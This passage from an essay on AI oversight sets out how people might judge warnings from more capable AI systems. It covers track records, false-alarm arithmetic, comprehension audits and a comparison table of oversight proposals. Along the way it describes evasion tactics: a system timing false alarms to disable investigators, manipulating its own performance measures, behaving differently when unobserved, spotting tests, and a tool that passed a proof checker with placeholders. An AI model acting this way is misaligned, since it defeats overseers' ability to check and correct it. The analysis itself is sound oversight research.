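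Agreement counts as evidence only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. A guru's followers add no evidence by repeating what the guru says, and neither do extra copies of the same AI model. Models from different companies are only somewhat better, because they learn from much of the same text. A second system's agreement would be stronger evidence if that system had worked from different data.

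Only someone competent to judge a system's expertise can certify it. Evaluators can test the system on questions with known answers, but nobody can examine it in a subject where it has surpassed everyone.

Overseers who cannot follow a warning can still judge it partly by what the system would gain if they heeded it. If a system warns that a rival's monitoring software is dangerous and should be replaced with its own, overseers have an obvious reason for suspicion. They have less reason if heeding the warning would lead to the system's shutdown. But this check is less dependable for an AI than for a salesman, whose aims people roughly know, because developers cannot yet reliably tell what an AI is aiming at.

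A gap in ability weakens track records less than it weakens other evidence. A novice who cannot follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether the eclipse happens. The novice needs to understand only the prediction, and can record how often the expert is right.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that an overseer could rely even on track records if the gap in ability were extreme. Rost compares a superintelligent system with authority over one area of government to a central bank. Legislators may not know how to set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. But they all depend on legislators' ability to judge the bank's performance, so with a far stronger system they would all weaken together.

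Rost gives two reasons why the system's performance would be hard to judge. Its actions would change events so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise. It could also anticipate and influence the measures used to judge it. Overseers might look for better measures, but checking whether the new ones captured what they cared about would require the ability they lack.

This argument is strongest for the kind of system Rost assumes, one that outperforms people at nearly everything and has the power to act. A system that is far ahead only in chemistry would struggle to disguise the number of deaths on a ward. Rost suggests limiting such a system's authority to areas where people can judge it by results. For warnings, this means relying on trust mainly where people could easily recognise the harm.

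A warning is only advice, but overseers who obey every warning they cannot assess have in effect let the system decide. Rost describes how legislatures might hand over one area after another to a system because it keeps doing better than they do, with each step looking sensible.

### When a probable false alarm is worth heeding

A good track record does not mean that a particular alarm is probably true. Suppose harm occurs in one case in 1,000, and a system flags 90% of the harmful cases but also raises an alarm in 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 cases:

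- 100 are harmful, and the system flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the system raises an alarm in 4,995 of them.

Of the 5,085 alarms, only 90 are true, so the probability of harm after an alarm is 90/5,085, or about 1.8%. That is about 18 times the probability before the alarm, but the alarm is still very probably false.

It may nevertheless be worth heeding. Let C be the cost of heeding an alarm, L the loss if the harm happens, and p the probability of harm after an alarm. If heeding always prevents the harm, it pays on average when

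pL > C, or L/C > 1/p.

Here 1/p is about 56, so closing a factory for a day at a cost of £1 million would be worthwhile if the accident would cost more than about £56 million. Overseers who follow this rule will close the factory unnecessarily about 55 times for each accident they prevent. They should expect this, or they may stop listening to the warnings.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

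| Situation | Probability of harm after an alarm | Heeding pays if L/C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The system described above | 1.8% | 56 |
| It also raises false alarms when it would gain from them, in a tenth of the harmless cases it would otherwise pass | 0.6% | 162 |
| It is less accurate in cases people cannot check, flagging 60% of harms with 20% false alarms | 0.3% | 334 |
| The system is as first described, and an independent test with the same accuracy also signals danger | 24% | 4 |

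The second row understates the problem with a sender that gains from false alarms, because the sender can choose when to raise them. It might wait until a shutdown would disable the team investigating it. If heeding each of these alarms cost ten times as much as heeding an honest mistake, L would have to be about 1,100 times the ordinary cost.

A sender that knows the rule can also exaggerate the loss. If overseers act whenever L is more than 56 times C, the sender can make them act by describing a large enough disaster. Overseers should therefore estimate L themselves, and should not accept a less credible warning because it is more frightening.

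The third row uses invented figures, since nobody can measure accuracy in cases nobody can check. The system's reliability may drop in those cases because they are harder, or because it behaves differently when it detects that no one will catch it. Overseers could include some cases that look uncheckable but whose answers they secretly know, although a much stronger system might recognise these as tests.

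Even in cases the overseers can check, a record of rare harms takes a long time to build. After 10,000 cases, they would have seen only about ten harms. A system that detects 70% of harms would flag at least nine of the ten about 15% of the time, so the overseers could mistake it for one that detects 90%.

An independent test helps far more than a slightly better record. If the test also indicates danger, the estimated probability of harm rises from 1.8% to 24%. Heeding the warning is then worthwhile even if the harm would be only about four times as great as the loss from heeding it. The caged bird beside the charcoal was such a test. A test that the system designed, or that relies on the same faulty sensor as the system, is not independent and may add nothing.

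*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) proposes requiring AI systems to supply machine-checkable proofs for claims that can be put in mathematical form, whenever an important decision depends on the systems' reasoning. Park acknowledges that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. In one case, an automated system that researchers used to translate an AI's disproof of a geometry conjecture into Lean filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checker's tests but proved nothing.

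### Stopping until people understand

Overseers could halt the work until they understand it, instead of trusting the sender. Bodkin and colleagues propose making this a rule for AI research through oral examinations called comprehension audits. The team responsible for a piece of work would need to understand its design, code and decisions deeply and be familiar with its findings, but would need to know only as much about the AI model's internal workings as the industry generally does.

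The meeting would last perhaps ninety minutes, and the team would get too little notice to cram for it. No one person would have to know everything, but someone would have to answer each important question, and the team should have understood the answers when it did the work. If the team failed, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything.

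Auditors could check a random sample of a company's projects. If a quarter of the projects would fail, auditing 17 of them would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need to check 90 for the same chance. No company has tried this method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's.

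They argue for audits because they expect the volume of AI output to defeat oversight long before its ideas become incomprehensible. In the open-source projects they studied, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. These figures show that reviewers' attention is stretched, but they don't measure how soon AI ideas might become incomprehensible. The AI-made proofs of 2026 give some further support to the view that volume is the earlier problem, since mathematicians struggled with millions of lines of code and have not yet reported a concept that specialists could not learn.

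The lenient standard for a model's internal workings leaves a gap, because many warnings about AI would concern those workings. Suppose a system warns that a change in training has given a new model a hidden aim. The team could pass the audit by explaining its code, decisions and results, even if no one could tell whether the warning was true. Bodkin and colleagues could hardly set a stricter standard, since every team would fail it.

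Waiting for an explanation is more dangerous when the harm has already begun. If a company has not yet released a model, it can heed the warning by delaying the release while people study it. If the charcoal is already burning, waiting for an explanation amounts to ignoring the warning. In the First Clinic, each month without handwashing led to about 25 deaths at the earlier death rate, and about 30 years passed before Louis Pasteur grew the responsible bacteria from a patient's blood. Overseers should therefore stop the dangerous activity while they try to understand the warning.

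Pausing an activity also has drawbacks, because people lose its benefits and a less careful competitor may carry on. A dishonest system could stop any project by sending warnings nobody could understand. If the warning involves a closed concept, a pause "until people understand" would never end. Overseers could set a deadline for trying to understand the warning, then decide based on whatever tests and track record are available.

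### Recording what the decision depends on

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, offer a less absolute rule than stopping. They accept that nobody making a major safety decision can understand everything, and would have the decision-maker say in writing which parts they grasp directly and which they take on trust. For anything taken on trust, the decision-maker must explain why the trust is justified. The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand, with two questions for each entry:

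1. Do I grasp this?
2. Does my decision depend on grasping it?

If the family with the charcoal kept such a register, it would have an entry for how the gas acts on the blood. They can decide to leave the room without understanding this, but they need to understand it to judge whether a rescued sleeper is out of danger. How serious a gap in understanding is therefore depends on the decision being made.

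Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent. The exercise led them to replace the decision to deploy the agent with the less risky decision to invest in more safeguards and evidence first. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not run them, so nobody knows how well the tests work. They also warn that an AI inside an organisation could influence the review, for example by making the safety case too complicated to follow.

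The second question can be hard to answer without understanding the mechanism. In the summer of 1847, doctors in Vienna might have written that the washing rule did not depend on what the particles were, and in October they would have learned that it did. A decision-maker should therefore hesitate to write "no" beside a mechanism nobody understands, especially if the decision will be hard to reverse.

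### What each proposal asks of the overseer

Proposals that require less understanding from the overseer generally require more trust. A chain of overseers can judge a warning about a concept that people could never learn, but only if every system in the chain is reliable. People can instead ask narrow questions in familiar terms, which Christiano argues are enough to report any harm that matters, but the answers have to be honest. Requiring people to understand the warning protects them most from a dishonest sender, but this approach is the first to fail when they cannot learn the concept.

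Overseers can combine proposals, because different parts of a warning need different responses. They might follow an instruction on trust if doing so takes little effort, test the predicted consequence over the following days, and study the mechanism for as long as similar dangers are likely to recur.

| Proposal | What the overseer must understand | Which obstacles defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The question and the final disputed statement | Length, if a flaw is too well hidden for either side to find; a missing or closed concept, if the dispute turns on it |
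| Splitting questions | Each part that people answer, and whether the parts cover the whole question | A missing or closed concept, if nobody notices that a part has been left out; distrust, if the system does the splitting |
| Chains of overseers | The verdict of the nearest system, and the reasons for relying on it | Distrust of any system in the chain |
| Narrow questions about consequences | The harm in familiar terms, and which questions to ask | Distrust, if the system may report what people would believe instead of what it knows |
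| Trust | The instruction, and the sender's record and interests | Distrust, especially if the record covers only cases people could check |
| Comprehension requirements | The mechanism, well enough to handle new cases without help | Length or a missing concept, if time runs out; a closed concept, always |
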